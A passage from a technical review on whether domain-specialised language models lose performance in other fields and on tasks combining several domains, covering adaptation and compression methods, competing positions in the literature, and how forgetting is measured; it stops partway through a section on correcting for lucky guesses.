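# Whether domain-specialised language models lose robustness when tasks need knowledge from several domains

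## Specialised models and tasks that need several domains

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. This skill also lets it answer questions and write documents on almost any subject. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. A hospital, law firm or bank may want something narrower, so developers often adapt a general model (the base model) to one field, or domain, to make a specialised model. They can train the base model further, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or do both.

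One motive for specialising a model is accuracy. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys such work in medicine, finance, chemistry and other fields, and starts from the observation that general models often lack the precise knowledge these fields require. Cost and privacy are also motives. *TrimLLM* (Hu, Rosing and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of an understaffed clinic that runs a medical assistant on its own machines, so that sensitive data need not leave the building.

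A language model uses one set of weights for every subject, so changing them to improve its work in medicine can also alter how it handles law. A specialised model may then do worse on tasks entirely within another field, and also on tasks that combine its own field with another. Evidence of the first problem does not show that the second occurs.

### Adapting a model by further training

Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task, next-word prediction, using a large body of text from one domain. PMC-LLaMA, for instance, is the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model after five passes of further training on 4.9 million biomedical articles. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Google made Med-PaLM 2 this way, by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on several collections of medical questions.

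In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of medical models typically apply it after SFT. The grading can be simple. For example, the developers of AlphaMed, a medical model, rewarded it only for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions.

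Any of these methods can update every weight in the model, which is expensive when the model is large. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For each matrix that the developer chooses to adapt, LoRA sets

W = W0 + BA

where W0 is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training leaves W0 fixed and changes only A and B, so it adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model begins its training identical to the base model.

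LoRA's savings grow with the size of the model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Developers can also add the product BA, the LoRA adapter, into W0 before deployment so that it causes no delay, and subtract it later to recover the base model exactly. But while the adapter is active, every input passes through W0 + BA, including questions about contracts, so the base model's abilities may not survive.

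Two other methods supply domain knowledge without changing the model's weights. A system can look up documents and add them to the prompt, or a user can write the prompt more carefully. A model specialised only in these ways is still the base model, so it has not lost anything it learned in training.

### Making a model smaller

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns from both the correct answers and the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer, which carry more information than the correct answers alone. Developers of medical models also use "distillation" more loosely to mean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning written by a stronger model.

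Pruning removes the weights, neurons or whole layers that contribute least. To find them, engineers usually run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and measure what each part does. If the sample is medical, pruning removes the parts that contribute least to processing medical text. TrimLLM combines pruning with fine-tuning. After each pass through the training data, it scores the layers, drops the least important one and trains again. It could remove 16 of the 32 layers in a LLaMA model with almost no drop in accuracy on a set of medical exam questions. Hu, Rosing and Zhang acknowledge that the model becomes less general as a result.

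Expert pruning applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). *UMoE* (2026) describes a typical procedure. It runs the model on text from the target domain and scores each expert by the average size of its output on the tokens for which the router chose it, weighted by how strongly the router favoured it. It then keeps the highest-scoring half of the experts in every layer.

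*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports the effect of removing the experts that ranked high for mathematics but for no other domain tested. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 77.1 to 67.3, while its score on a science test fell by 1.7 points and its score on a coding test rose by about 2. An expert that seems inactive on medical text may therefore be important for another field.

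Quantisation keeps every part of the model but stores each weight with fewer bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needs of a seven-billion-parameter model at about 13 gigabytes with 16 bits per weight, 7 gigabytes with 8 bits and 4 gigabytes with 4 bits. The 4-bit version is small enough for some smartphones. However, the model loses numerical precision throughout, whatever the subject of the question.

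### Early history of forgetting

Concern about this kind of loss is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 "ones" sums, which add 1 to a digit from 1 to 9 in either order, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding "twos" sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers to the ones sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they were down to 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of the ones sums. McCloskey and Cohen named the effect catastrophic interference, and many later writers call it catastrophic forgetting. They attributed it to the network's single set of shared weights, which also allows a network to generalise.

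Other early researchers found that a network that seemed to have lost its old associations could often relearn them very quickly, so something must have remained, although later studies found that not all forgetting was this shallow. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tested this in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on invented biographies and then only on biographies of new people. In one setup, its recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on the old biographies, and then slowly declined. Their explanation is that the new training first shifts all the old memories together, which hides them, and meanwhile changes them one by one, which wears them away. A wrong answer after training doesn't show whether a memory is hidden or worn away, so "forgetting" here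 covers both and means that the model now gets wrong what it used to get right.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, an early landmark in adapting language models by domain, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a general model that is very small by present standards, separately on biomedical papers, computer-science papers, news and product reviews. They called this domain-adaptive pretraining. The adapted models beat RoBERTa on seven of eight tasks from their home domains and tied on the eighth. For example, RoBERTa scored 81.9 on a test of relations between chemicals and proteins. Biomedical training raised the score to 84.2, while training on product reviews instead lowered it to 79.4. Adaptation to an irrelevant domain usually hurt performance, though two computer-science tasks gained a little from training on news.

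Gururangan and colleagues also measured how well each model guessed hidden words in each kind of text, using a loss for which lower is better. Biomedical training reduced the loss on biomedical papers from 1.32 to 0.99 and raised it on news from 1.08 to 1.69. On computer-science papers, whose language is closer to that of biomedicine, the loss stayed at 1.63. These are old results from a small model, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. They do suggest that other domains should not be treated as one group, because performance in a neighbouring field may not fall at all.

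### Three kinds of test

Suppose a hospital has a language model specialised in medicine. A doctor gives it a patient's symptoms (fever, a stiff neck, pain in bright light) and asks for the most likely diagnosis. This is an in-domain task. The purchasing office then asks the same model whether a clause in a supplier's contract lets the hospital recover its losses when a scanner breaks down. Answering requires knowledge of contract law but not medicine, so this task is out-of-domain.

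Now a researcher asks whether the hospital may share a patient's head scan with a university for a study. This is a cross-domain task because the answer depends on both medical imaging and data-protection law. A detailed head scan can record the shape of the face, so the patient may be recognisable even after their name is deleted from the file. Under data-protection law, information still traceable to a person generally counts as personal data, and a hospital may pass on health data for research only under certain conditions. A model with only the legal knowledge may assume that deleting the name is enough, while a model with only the medical knowledge may recognise that the face is visible but miss its legal importance.

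In this section, a "cross-domain" task is one where a single question needs knowledge from several domains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this sense to build their benchmark MMLU-CD in *Can LoRA Fusion Support Cross-Domain Tasks in Cloud-Edge Collaboration?* The term causes some confusion because much of the older literature uses it less strictly to refer to domain shift, in which each test question belongs to one domain, but that domain differs from the one in training.

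A model that handles the symptoms and the contract may fail on the scan because the tests cover different facts. Questions about a diagnosis or a liability clause do not test knowledge of faces in scans or rules for research. Another possible reason is that it is not obvious which fields the scan question requires. A contract clause is recognisably legal, whereas a question about a head scan looks medical, and a model with heavy medical training may treat it as only medical.

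Errors also accumulate. If a model gets the medical step right nine times in ten and the legal step eight times in ten, and the errors are independent, it will get both right in only 72% of cases. It must then combine the two, which depends more on reasoning than on recall, and these abilities do not always decline at the same rate. In *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, one pruning method left the general model Llama 3.1 8B with about 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Those tests did not combine domains, so the result is only indirect evidence about cross-domain tasks. It does mean that a model could score well on factual questions in medicine and in law but still be weak at using the two together.

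A model's weakness in one domain doesn't show that it will fail tasks combining that domain with another, so cross-domain ability has to be tested directly. A medical model that has become poor at contract law might still answer a legal question about a scan, because the legal part is elementary or the user has pasted the relevant statute into the prompt. Medical training might even help if the medical part is harder. Scores don't always carry over even within a single domain. Ren and colleagues found a pronounced gap between medical models' results on exam questions and their accuracy on clinical decisions drawn from hospital data.

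### Three comparisons

Judging whether a specialised model has lost something also requires a baseline, and studies choose different ones. The most direct is the model's own base model. The specialised model starts from its weights, so any difference between the two is the effect of the adaptation. Gururangan and colleagues used this baseline when they compared each adapted model with RoBERTa.

A hospital with one modest computer must instead choose among the models that fit on it, so it needs to compare the specialised model with a general model of the same size. If developers have only fine-tuned the specialised model, its base model is one candidate for this comparison, although a newer general model may be stronger. If they have pruned or distilled it, the base model is larger and will not fit. A comparison with the strongest general model available would show whether the hospital needs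 a specialised model at all, provided it can afford the general model and may lawfully send its data to an outside provider.

The answers can differ widely. For example, a medical model pruned from eight billion parameters to four billion might score 60% on questions of contract law, while its base model scores 72%, a general four-billion-parameter model scores 55%, and the strongest general model scores 93%. The adaptation lowered the score by 12 points, yet the medical model is still the best choice for the small machine, even on law. The 33-point gap to the strongest model matters to a buyer, but it is almost useless for measuring the harm from specialisation, because the two models also differ in size, training data and probably age.

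## Four views of what specialisation costs

Researchers disagree about how much a specialised model loses, what causes the loss, and whether it matters in practice. Most hold some version of four positions: that specialisation makes models brittle, that the damage comes from poor training methods, that a specialist can be narrow because other models can handle the tasks it can't, and that general models are now good enough to make most specialists unnecessary. Someone can hold more than one of these, for example by accepting that medical training damages a model's knowledge of law while arguing that a hospital should send its legal questions to another model.

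### Specialisation makes models brittle

The case for brittleness starts from the fact that all domains share the same weights, so training for one can damage performance in another. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, which it uses for both a legal task and a medical task. Its error is (w − 1)² on the legal task and (w − 3)² on the medical task, so the best value of w is 1 for the legal task and 3 for the medical task. The base model has w = 1. If each step of medical training moves w half the remaining distance to 3, w goes from 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75. The medical error falls from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.06. The legal error rises from 0 to 1, 2.25 and 3.06, with no legal examples in the training data to limit it.

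Compression does its damage by removing capacity, and pruning guided by medical text takes no account of law.

Specialisation is expected to do the most harm on cross-domain tasks, because errors in their parts accumulate, but it can also help, depending on which part was weak before the training. If a base model scores 90% on both the medical and the legal part of a question, with independent errors, it gets the whole question right in 81% of cases. A specialised version that scores 95% on the medical part and 60% on the legal part does so in only 57%. If the base model instead scores 50% on the medical part and 90% on the legal part, it succeeds in 45% of cases, and a specialised version that scores 90% and 70% succeeds in 63%.

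Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) give an example of the brittle behaviour in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. Given the input "Hello, world!", one fine-tuned model replied with a quantity of carbohydrate, whereas its base model recognised that the input was not about food. When a user described a meal in another language, the fine-tuned model gave a better estimate than the base model but in the wrong language. Tang and colleagues note that losing either ability can spoil the whole answer. *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a similar problem with legal calculations, where a model must apply arithmetic and legal knowledge together, and treats this as harder than only retaining the arithmetic. The tasks in both works combine a domain with a general ability,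 such as writing in the user's language or doing arithmetic, so they are close to cross-domain tasks but not quite the same.

In *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey of reasoning models in 28 scientific disciplines, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about research. They observe that complex research questions often need knowledge from several fields, but existing specialised models often cover only one. For example, DrugReason predicts whether regulators will approve a small-molecule drug, and BioReason reasons about genomic data. They attribute this limitation mainly to narrow training datasets rather than to overwriting. Collecting more datasets would not be enough, because the models also need examples of how to solve a problem with knowledge from different fields. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse when the tasks conflict. However, they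 report that small specialised models often beat much larger general ones within their own domain.

If specialisation makes models brittle, a specialised model should score below its base model both in other domains and on cross-domain tasks, and the shortfall in other domains should grow with the amount of training or compression. This position would be weaker if specialised models kept their base models' scores in other domains, or if they got worse at law but no worse at questions that combine law and medicine.

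### The argument of "Fragile Mastery"

Jha and Paudel (2025) state this position most directly in *Fragile Mastery*, a paper on language models that run on phones and other small devices. They argue that the usual ways of fitting a model to one domain improve its performance there but sharply reduce it elsewhere. They support this with a case study, a figure from earlier research and a theorem, all of which have serious problems.

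The case study is a healthcare chatbot with 10.5 million parameters that runs on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Jha and Paudel fine-tuned it on 50,000 medical dialogues and stored each weight in 4 bits. Its F1 score was 0.95 on diagnostic questions and 0.40 on questions outside medicine. F1 balances how much of the correct answer a response contains against how much of the response is correct, and a perfect score is 1. On the questions outside medicine, the chatbot sometimes gave incoherent replies, for example because it took "weather" to mean "fever".

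Jha and Paudel attribute this to fine-tuning that overwrote general knowledge, but they do not report how the model scored on the outside questions before fine-tuning, or how a general model of the same size would have scored. The chatbot is more than 600 times smaller than a seven-billion-parameter model, so it may never have had much general knowledge to lose. The outside questions also include requests for today's weather and the way to the nearest hospital, which no language model can answer from its weights alone. The results show that a tiny medical chatbot performs poorly outside medicine, but they do not show that specialisation is the cause.

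In the abstract of *Fragile Mastery*, Jha and Paudel give a fall of 12 to 29% in F1 scores on general tasks, which they did not measure themselves. They credit the figure to "Liu et al.", but the title in their reference list is that of a paper by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. Luo and colleagues did find forgetting when they trained general models with about one to seven billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text and composing a headline. None of these tasks belongs to a professional domain. They measured accuracy, not F1, on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. In their main results, the average relative fall ranged from 6.5% to 28.4%, depending on the model and the ability, rather than from 12 to 29%. Jha and Paudel later apply the same 12 to 29% to MobileBERT,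 a small model for phones that Luo and colleagues did not test.

The theorem is meant to show that compression widens the gap between a model's own domain and the rest. Jha and Paudel define this generalisation gap as

G = (S_in − S_out) / S_in

where S_in is the model's score inside its domain and S_out is its score outside. The theorem states that

G ≥ c × CR / √N

where CR is the compression ratio (the original size divided by the compressed size), N is the number of parameters and c is a constant whose value they do not give. A heavily compressed small model would therefore have a large gap.

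The proof makes two assumptions. The error inside the domain, ε, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as models grow, and compression multiplies the error outside the domain by CR while leaving the error inside it unchanged. The proof then puts these errors into the formula where the definition has scores:

(ε − CR × ε) / ε = 1 − CR

The error ε cancels out, and the size of the model disappears with it. The result, 1 − CR, is also negative for every compressed model. A model compressed to half its size would have a gap of −1, although the theorem requires a positive gap. The proof nevertheless ends by treating 1 − CR as roughly equal to c × CR/√N, which does not follow.

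The mistake can be repaired. If a score is one minus the error, the same assumptions give

G = ε(CR − 1) / (1 − ε)

This gap is positive, grows with compression and shrinks as the model gets larger, as Jha and Paudel intended. But it does so only because the proof assumes what it needed to prove, that compression harms other domains but not the model's own. The repaired formula also gives no gap when CR is 1, so it cannot explain any loss from fine-tuning without compression. It also overestimates the chatbot's score outside its domain. With an error of 0.05 inside the domain and the 8-to-1 compression that Jha and Paudel report, the formula gives 0.60, well above the 0.40 they found.

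Jha and Paudel write that "Blanchet et al." validated the theorem, but the preprint number in that reference belongs to an unrelated paper by Dziugaite (2017), *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. That paper derives guarantees on test error for networks with many more parameters than training examples, and does not support a claim about compression and other domains.

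A sensible hypothesis remains that compressing a model for one domain reduces its performance more in other domains than in its own, that the difference grows with the compression ratio, and that small models lose more than large ones. To test it, researchers would have to compress several base models at several ratios and score every version inside and outside the domain. The part about size is especially uncertain. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, which involved no compression, the relative loss of knowledge in the BLOOMZ family of models rose with size, from 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% at 7.1 billion. The larger models lost more because they started with higher scores and all the models finished close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four options.

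### The loss comes from how the model is trained

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that fine-tuned models often forget, but attribute much of the severe forgetting in earlier studies to overly aggressive training.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why forgetting might be avoidable. Its legal answer is u, which should be 1, and its medical answer is u + v, which should be 3. The base model has u = 1 and v = 0. Both weights affect the medical answer equally, so medical training raises both by the same amount and stops at u = 2 and v = 1. The medical answer is now right, but the legal answer has changed from 1 to 2. Both answers would have been right with u = 1 and v = 2. Training missed this solution because the medical examples gave it no reason to leave u unchanged. A few legal examples in the training data, or a penalty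 for changing u, would have led to it. Real models have billions of weights, so they should have much more room for such solutions than the one-weight model suggests.

Lin and colleagues concentrate on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step of training. They report that a smaller rate avoids most of the general loss while keeping similar gains in the target domain. The toy model does not predict this, since smaller steps there lead to the same end point more slowly. Lin and colleagues therefore offer a separate theoretical argument. They measure how well a model fits a body of text by how compactly the model could encode it. Under certain assumptions, if fine-tuning improves the fit to the domain by an amount Δ, the fit to general text worsens by at most

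k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term. They do not affect the first, which grows with the amount the model learns about its domain. The formula is also only a ceiling, so a model trained with large steps might lose much less than it allows. It therefore supports the claim that gentle training is safer, but leaves open whether any training is free of loss.

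This argument casts doubt on some of the evidence for brittleness. Lin and colleagues recommend learning rates nearer 0.000001, and note that many studies with severe forgetting used 0.000005 or 0.00002. Luo and colleagues used 0.00002. Jha and Paudel trained their chatbot at 0.00005, but that comparison is rough because very small models like theirs usually need higher rates.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tried removed the trade-off completely, and that in some cases a larger learning rate gave noticeably better results in the target domain but caused more forgetting. Their tests of general ability covered mathematics, coding and following instructions, so they provide little evidence on whether a medical model keeps its knowledge of law, and none on tasks that need both. Lin and colleagues also do not address compression, where better training might help a pruned model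 recover but cannot restore the weights that pruning removed.

If training method is the main cause, models trained by different methods should differ widely in how much they forget, even when they learn the same domain equally well. This view would be wrong if careful experiments that compared many methods at the same level of domain skill found roughly the same amount of forgetting every time.

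### A specialist need not be broad

Some researchers care about whether a whole system can handle a task, and a system may contain many language models. They don't expect each model to cover every domain, just as a hospital that employs lawyers doesn't expect its radiologist to draft contracts.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, makes this case for agentic systems, which use language models to carry out a job in steps, calling on tools or other models along the way. Most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting data from a document. Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are powerful enough for such steps and cost less. They also consider small models better suited to these steps, because developers can quickly fine-tune them to produce exactly the required format. They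 estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers could then add a new skill to the system by adding a small expert, an approach the paper calls "Lego-like". The system would still call a large model for open conversation and general reasoning, but sparingly.

Belcak and colleagues also consider an objection that bears on cross-domain tasks. Some research suggests that large models contain a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that combines information from different languages and kinds of data. If small models lack room for such a hub, they may be worse at transferring knowledge between domains. Belcak and colleagues reply that a hub helps only with complex inputs, and that an agentic system breaks a complex problem into parts so simple that the hub would add little.

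This reply works only if a problem can be split without first understanding it. For example, a hospital may ask whether it can share a patient's head scan. Splitting this question into medical and legal parts requires knowing that the scan can reveal the patient's face and that this matters in law. A router that responds only to the word "scan" may send the whole question to the medical model. A strong general model could probably split the question correctly, but the system would then rely on a generalist for the hardest step.

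Other supporters of small models partly concede this. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones for the most difficult cases, including complex multi-step reasoning and safety-critical judgement. Many cross-domain questions in medicine or law would fall into one of these categories.

Specialists can also be combined without splitting the task. In *KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026), contributors fine-tune separate copies of one base model on different domains, and a small router then learns how much weight to give each copy's prediction for every token. Kumaresan finds that each specialist forgets material outside its domain and that the router restores the lost coverage. However, every specialist has to process every token, so ten specialists need about ten times the computation of one. This loses much of the reduction in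 computation that attracts Belcak and colleagues. Tang and colleagues propose a simpler method, which requires running two models in sequence. The specialist answers first, and its base model then reads that answer and writes the final one.

Jha and Paudel propose a similar remedy because they think ordinary specialists are brittle. Their model, GEM, has an internal router that sends each token to a pathway for one of eight domains, or to a general pathway if no domain seems at least 70% likely.

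If this position is right, a system of specialists should do well across many domains even when each member does badly outside its own. Its failures on cross-domain tasks should mostly come from errors in routing or in splitting the problem, which better routers could fix. The position would be seriously weakened if systems still failed when each part of a question went to the right specialist, because the difficulty would then lie in putting the parts together. Cost could also count against it. Belcak and colleagues accept that a provider can keep one large general model fully used more easily than many small specialists, and that it is not yet clear which arrangement is cheaper.

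### General models already do the job

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) question the assumption, shared by the positions so far, that specialisation brings a substantial gain. They suggest that strong general models may already have much of the medical knowledge that continued pretraining is supposed to add. Developers of medical models often train on public biomedical articles, which may already have been in the base model's original training data. Training on them again would then add little.

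Jeong and colleagues argue that unfair comparisons have hidden this. Developers often compared a new medical model only with models of a different size or design, not with its own base model. When they did include the base model, they often gave both models the same prompt. Language models are very sensitive to a prompt's wording and examples, so a prompt that suits the medical model can make the base model look worse than it is. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested whether the differences could be due to chance. Under these conditions, nearly all of the ten medical models they examined failed to improve consistently on their base models.

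This makes the losses matter more, because even a small loss in law is not worth accepting if a medical model is no better at medicine than its base model. It also suggests that the case for specialising will weaken over time, since each new generation of general models learns from more text and leaves less for further training to add. Jeong and colleagues note that by the time of their study, the general model Llama 3 8B already ranked above a 70-billion-parameter medical model on a public leaderboard of medical tests.

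The argument is weakest when the base model performs poorly before fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues chose two tasks that open general models did badly, because fine-tuning has the most to offer there. The tasks were calculating clinical scores from patient notes and judging whether a product matches a shopper's search. In Tang and colleagues' nutrition task, fine-tuning cut the average error by more than half, from 35.3 to 16.4. Private records and unusual formats are also less likely than published articles to have been in the base model's training data. And a strong general model does not help a hospital that cannot afford it or may not send it patient data.

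If this position is right, specialisation should bring small gains when it adds public textbook knowledge and larger gains when it adds rare skills or private data. Both gains should shrink as general models improve. It would be evidence against this position if a specialised model clearly beat its own base model on well-known medical material when both had equally good prompts.

### Where the views part

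Some of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Jha and Paudel compare a chatbot's score in medicine with its score in other fields, Lin and colleagues compare a model before and after training, and Belcak and colleagues focus on what a whole system can do for its price, so all three could be right about the same model.

Other disagreements are about facts. One is whether learning a domain necessarily causes forgetting, or whether forgetting is a side effect of learning the domain badly. Only experiments that hold the gain in the domain constant can distinguish these explanations. The answer may differ for compression, which removes some of the model's capacity. Another disagreement is whether a model that has become worse at law must also become worse at questions that combine law and medicine. Either result is possible given how errors combine. Ferdinan and colleagues point to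 a further possibility, that models fail at such questions because they have never seen examples of fields being combined.

Researchers disagree about whether a system of several models can split cross-domain tasks into parts that specialists can handle separately, and whether the splitting itself needs a generalist. The remaining question is how much a model gains from specialising when the comparison is fair. The size of that gain determines how much loss in other domains a hospital or law firm should be willing to accept.

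## How the loss is measured

The same set of test scores can make a specialised model look badly damaged or almost unharmed, depending on which scores a study compares. Some common measures leave out the base model, and others use averages that hide the losses they are meant to detect.

### Three metrics, one ratio

Jha and Paudel propose three metrics in *Fragile Mastery*. One is the generalisation gap from their theorem, GG = (S_in − S_out) / S_in, where S_out is an average if there are several outside domains. The Cross-Domain Transfer Ratio (CDTR) takes a single outside domain and divides the score there, S_other, by the home score, S_in:

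CDTR = S_other / S_in

The Domain Specialization Index (DSI) returns to the average and turns the fraction over:

DSI = S_in / S_out

GG, CDTR and DSI all express the ratio of outside to inside performance. Since S_out / S_in equals 1 − GG, DSI equals 1 / (1 − GG). CDTR equals 1 − GG when there is one outside domain; when there are several, each has its own CDTR, and their average is 1 − GG. For example, a legal model that scores 0.90 on law and 0.62 elsewhere has a GG of 0.31, a CDTR of 0.69 and a DSI of 1.45. Anyone who knows one of these numbers can work out the other two, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

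Jha and Paudel nevertheless interpret GG and DSI separately. For their medical chatbot, they take a GG of 0.58 as a sign of "extreme fragility" but a DSI of 2.11 as "moderate specialization". The two values don't match because they calculated GG from an outside score of 0.40 and DSI from an outside average of 0.45. Using 0.40 for both would give a DSI of 2.38. Their figures for their own model, GEM, conflict more seriously. They report a GG of 0.10 and DSIs between 1.5 and 2.1, but a GG of 0.10 implies a DSI of 1.11.

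A larger problem is that none of the metrics includes the base model's score. Jha and Paudel compare the chatbot's GG of 58% with the 12 to 29% fall they cite from earlier research, and conclude that the chatbot is unusually fragile. But that range is meant to describe models before and after training, whereas GG compares one model's results on two different tests. A model can have a large GG because the outside tests are harder, and its GG may have been just as large before specialisation.

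### A worked example from TrimLLM

In *TrimLLM*, Hu and colleagues specialised LLaMA-7B separately for five question sets, keeping 40% of its parameters each time, and then tested the original model and every specialised version on all five. The sets cover everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), school science (SciQ), medical exams (MedMCQA), law and finance. The law and finance test questions come from the law and economics parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

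With SciQ as the home domain, the base LLaMA-7B model scores 89.7 on SciQ and 77.4, 22.4, 32.1 and 33.6 on the other four sets, an average of 41.4. Its GG is therefore 1 − 41.4/89.7, or 0.54. The version specialised for SciQ scores 91.2 on SciQ and 61.5, 18.9, 13.0 and 16.5 on the other sets, an average of 27.5, which gives a GG of 0.70. More than three-quarters of that gap was already present in the base model. The same calculation for medicine and law gives very different gaps.

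| Home domain | Home score before | Home score after | Average elsewhere before | Average elsewhere after | GG before | GG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 89.7 | 91.2 | 41.4 | 27.5 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Medicine (MedMCQA) | 22.4 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 40.1 | −1.60 | 0.16 |
| Law | 32.1 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 40.7 | −0.74 | −0.03 |

The medical model's average score outside its own domain fell by 18 points, the legal model's by 15 and the science model's by 14. As a share of the base model's score, the losses were 31%, 27% and 34% respectively. The models differ much more on GG. The science model has by far the largest GG, while the medical model looks fairly robust and the legal model looks slightly better outside law than inside it. The medical and legal models have small gaps mainly because the tests in their own domains are hard.

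Calculating GG before and after specialisation doesn't solve the problem, because GG also rises when a model improves in its own domain. The medical model's GG rose by about 1.75, but the improvement in medicine alone would have raised it by 1.37 if its scores elsewhere had not changed. The difference between the base and specialised models' scores on the same test outside that domain avoids this confusion.

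### Harder tests and weaker models

Research on domain shift has had a similar difficulty. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, consider a model that learns its task in one domain (the source) and then has to perform it in another (the target). They distinguish two ways of measuring the drop:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

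SS is the source-trained model's score on source tests, and ST is its score on target tests. TT is the score that a model trained on the target domain would get on those same target tests. It follows that

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The term in brackets reflects how much harder the target domain is, even for a model trained on it. GG is the source drop divided by SS, so it includes this difference in difficulty.

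Calderon and colleagues illustrate the point with a model trained on domain A that scores 90 there and 75 in both B and C, a source drop of 15 points in each case. Suppose a model trained on B would score 80 in B, and a model trained on C would score only 70 in C. The model trained on A is then 5 points worse than the B model in B, but 5 points better than the C model in C. Its fall from 90 to 75 in C therefore reflects a harder domain, not a failure to generalise.

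The study measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, using 18 models and seven kinds of task. For fine-tuned models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the difference in difficulty between the two domains accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop but only 6% in the target drop. For models that wrote questions about a text, the figures were 96% and 2%. The domains were topics within a single task, such as reviews of books and reviews of kitchen goods. A science quiz and a medical exam probably differ more in difficulty than such topics do, so the source drop should be at least as misleading for professional domains.

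The target drop compares a specialised model with a specialist in the other field, so it still combines the first model's loss with the second model's gain from specialising. In the TrimLLM figures, the science model scores 91.2 in science and 13.0 in law, a source drop of 78.2 points. The law model scores 39.5 in law, so the target drop is 26.5 points and the other 51.7 points reflect the difference in difficulty. LLaMA-7B scored 32.1 in law before any specialisation. The law model therefore gained 7.4 of the 26.5 points by specialising in law, and the science model lost the remaining 19.1.

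The source drop can also suggest an improvement when there is a loss. The medical model scores 47.5 in medicine and 78.2 in science, so it appears to do better outside its field. But its base model scored 89.7 in science, so medical specialisation lowered its science score by 11.5 points.

### Counting answers that go from right to wrong

Comparing a model with its base still leaves the problem that an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore mark every question as right or wrong before training and again after it. Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right. If a_pre and a_post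 are the model's accuracy before and after,

a_post = a_pre − F + BT

The two averages give only the difference between F and BT. A medical model that scores 70% on 100 legal questions both before and after its training may have lost nothing, or it may have lost 30 correct answers and gained 30 others. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also stresses that before-and-after accuracy cannot reveal such losses, but counts them as a share of the questions the model originally got right. The 30 lost answers are 30% of all questions and 43% of the 70 the model originally got right, so a study needs to state which share it reports.

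Such offsetting changes occur in practice. Harmon and colleagues compared the general model Qwen2.5 7B with a version adapted to programming, and found a moderate amount of forgetting when they counted by question, though little judging by the averages. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with compression in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Compressed models could match the original's accuracy even though many answers had changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) sorts a pruned model's answers in the same way and warns that many of the newly correct ones may be lucky guesses, in which case accuracy overstates how much of the original model's ability remains.

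### Correcting for lucky guesses

Guessing also inflates the count of forgotten answers, since a correct guess before training can become a wrong one afterwards without any loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a language model either answers a multiple-choice question correctly from knowledge or picks one of the k options at random.

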